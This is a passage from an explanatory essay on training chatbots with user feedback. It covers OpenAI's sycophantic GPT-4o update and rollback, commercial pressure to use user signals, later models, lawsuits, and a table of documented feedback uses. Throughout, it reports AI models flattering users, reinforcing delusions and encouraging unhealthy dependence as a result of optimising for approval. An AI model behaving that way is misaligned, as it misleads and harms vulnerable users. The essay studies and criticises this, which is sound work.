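In the first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses a weakness of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users give before they know how the advice turned out. But OpenAI didn't say how it would measure long-term satisfaction. The choice matters, because a measure based on how often users return would have favored HH, which people came back to more often.

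A company also can't treat time spent with ChatGPT as evidence that it benefits users. Before the update, OpenAI and researchers at MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

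The second statement was more specific. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let some users try new versions early and give feedback. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. This last promise matters most here because it allows expert judges to overrule users' approval. OpenAI had already been paying experts to notice problems its metrics missed, but had followed the metrics instead.

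OpenAI described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. Many users hated the change, some describing it as losing a friend, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested both models with Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, yet many users preferred the older model. This disagreement is a reason not to treat either experts' or users' judgment as obviously right.

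OpenAI then faced commercial pressure in the opposite direction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In his memo, quoted in the Journal report that Low reproduced, he called for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of Chatbot Arena as an example of what this should achieve.

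Within eight months of the rollback, OpenAI's chief executive wanted to make more use of user feedback, though this need not repeat the earlier mistake. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances such feedback with expert review and other safeguards. Giving thumbs ratings a small weight in training might make answers warmer without making them dishonest, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the weight. The memo also asked for more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on facts about the user and earlier conversations. This can make answers more useful, but it also gives the model more information about the person whose approval it may be trained to win.

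OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. As the date approached, the company said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them felt that its successor, by then GPT-5.2, didn't understand them the same way.

Later models seem less sycophantic. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026. Researchers outside the company have also found improvements. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce apparent delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

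OpenAI also consulted more than 80 licensed mental health experts, whose advice shaped a new test of whether a model asks the right questions and recognises urgency. These outside experts help decide what counts as good behaviour in the conversations where users' own ratings are least reliable. We still don't know how much of the improvement came from changing the weight on user feedback, because OpenAI made many other changes to its models over the same period.

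### Lawsuits over training and human review

By October 2026 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm they attribute to GPT-4o. That month eight US states also sued the company over the safety of children and other vulnerable users. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* also covers the states' suit. According to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026), Arizona's attorney general said the complaint accuses OpenAI of building in a "trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms its safeguards. The allegation is about the result of training, and the states would still have to show what produced it. If the case gets far enough, OpenAI may have to disclose how it weighted its reward signals, which would answer some questions its own statements left open.

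Two other suits concern the conversations themselves. In one, a proposed class action filed in September 2026, two users allege that staff at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, as Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported. No court has tested the claim yet, and companies may review conversations for reasons other than producing rewards, such as looking for abuse. The complaint still illustrates a drawback of hired raters, who have to read a real user's conversation to judge it. Users can give a thumbs-up without anyone else reading the conversation.

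Collecting user feedback doesn't require a hired rater to read a conversation, but it still raises the question of consent, since a company that trains on a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down normally trains on the conversation too. In October 2026 lawyers sued OpenAI on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16, claiming that it had trained models on their private conversations. The lawyers argue that children can't sign away their rights without a parent's consent, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *OpenAI звинуватили у використанні "страхів, надій та секретів" дітей для навчання ШІ*. OpenAI's rules don't allow users under 13, but the plaintiffs say that its age checks are ineffective. Meta took a safer approach with BlenderBot by limiting the experiment to adults who had accepted terms about research use, though it would be harder to restrict an ordinary commercial product in this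 way.

### Documented uses by company

The table lists uses that companies or reporters have described. It leaves out products for which the only evidence is a feedback button.

| Company | Who or what supplied the judgment | Documented use | Date | What remains undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hired raters | Trained InstructGPT's reward model (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | How far current practice resembles this |
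| Anthropic | Paid crowdworkers | Trained an early assistant's reward models (Bai and colleagues) | 2022 | How far current practice resembles this |
| Meta | Users' thumbs and crowdworkers' labels | Trained BlenderBot 3x (Xu and colleagues) | 2022–23 | How much the thumbs contributed to the final model |
| Chai | Users' behaviour and star ratings | Chose among four drafts of each reply (Irvine and colleagues) | 2023 | Whether users were better off |
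| OpenAI | Users' choices between two answers | Trained GPT-4o, according to unnamed staff (Low); compared versions in A/B tests (OpenAI) | 2024–25 | The weight in training |
| Google | Contractors | Rated Gemini's answers, according to press reports (Techzine) | 2024 | Whether the ratings affected any reward |
| OpenAI | Users' thumbs | Added a reward signal to the April 2025 update; compared versions in A/B tests (OpenAI) | 2025 | The weight then and now, and the effect of this signal alone |
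| Meta | Users' hearts, alongside raters' judgments | Trained experimental versions of Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | 2025 | Whether Meta kept such a version after the test |
| Meta | Annotators, with predicted user signals | Trained AI characters, using the user signals only to help select examples (Nie and colleagues) | 2026 | Whether other Meta products work this way |
| Anthropic | Users' thumbs | Studied which potentially harmful conversations users liked (Sharma, McCain and colleagues) | 2026 | Whether the ratings also supply reward, which the analysis doesn't establish |
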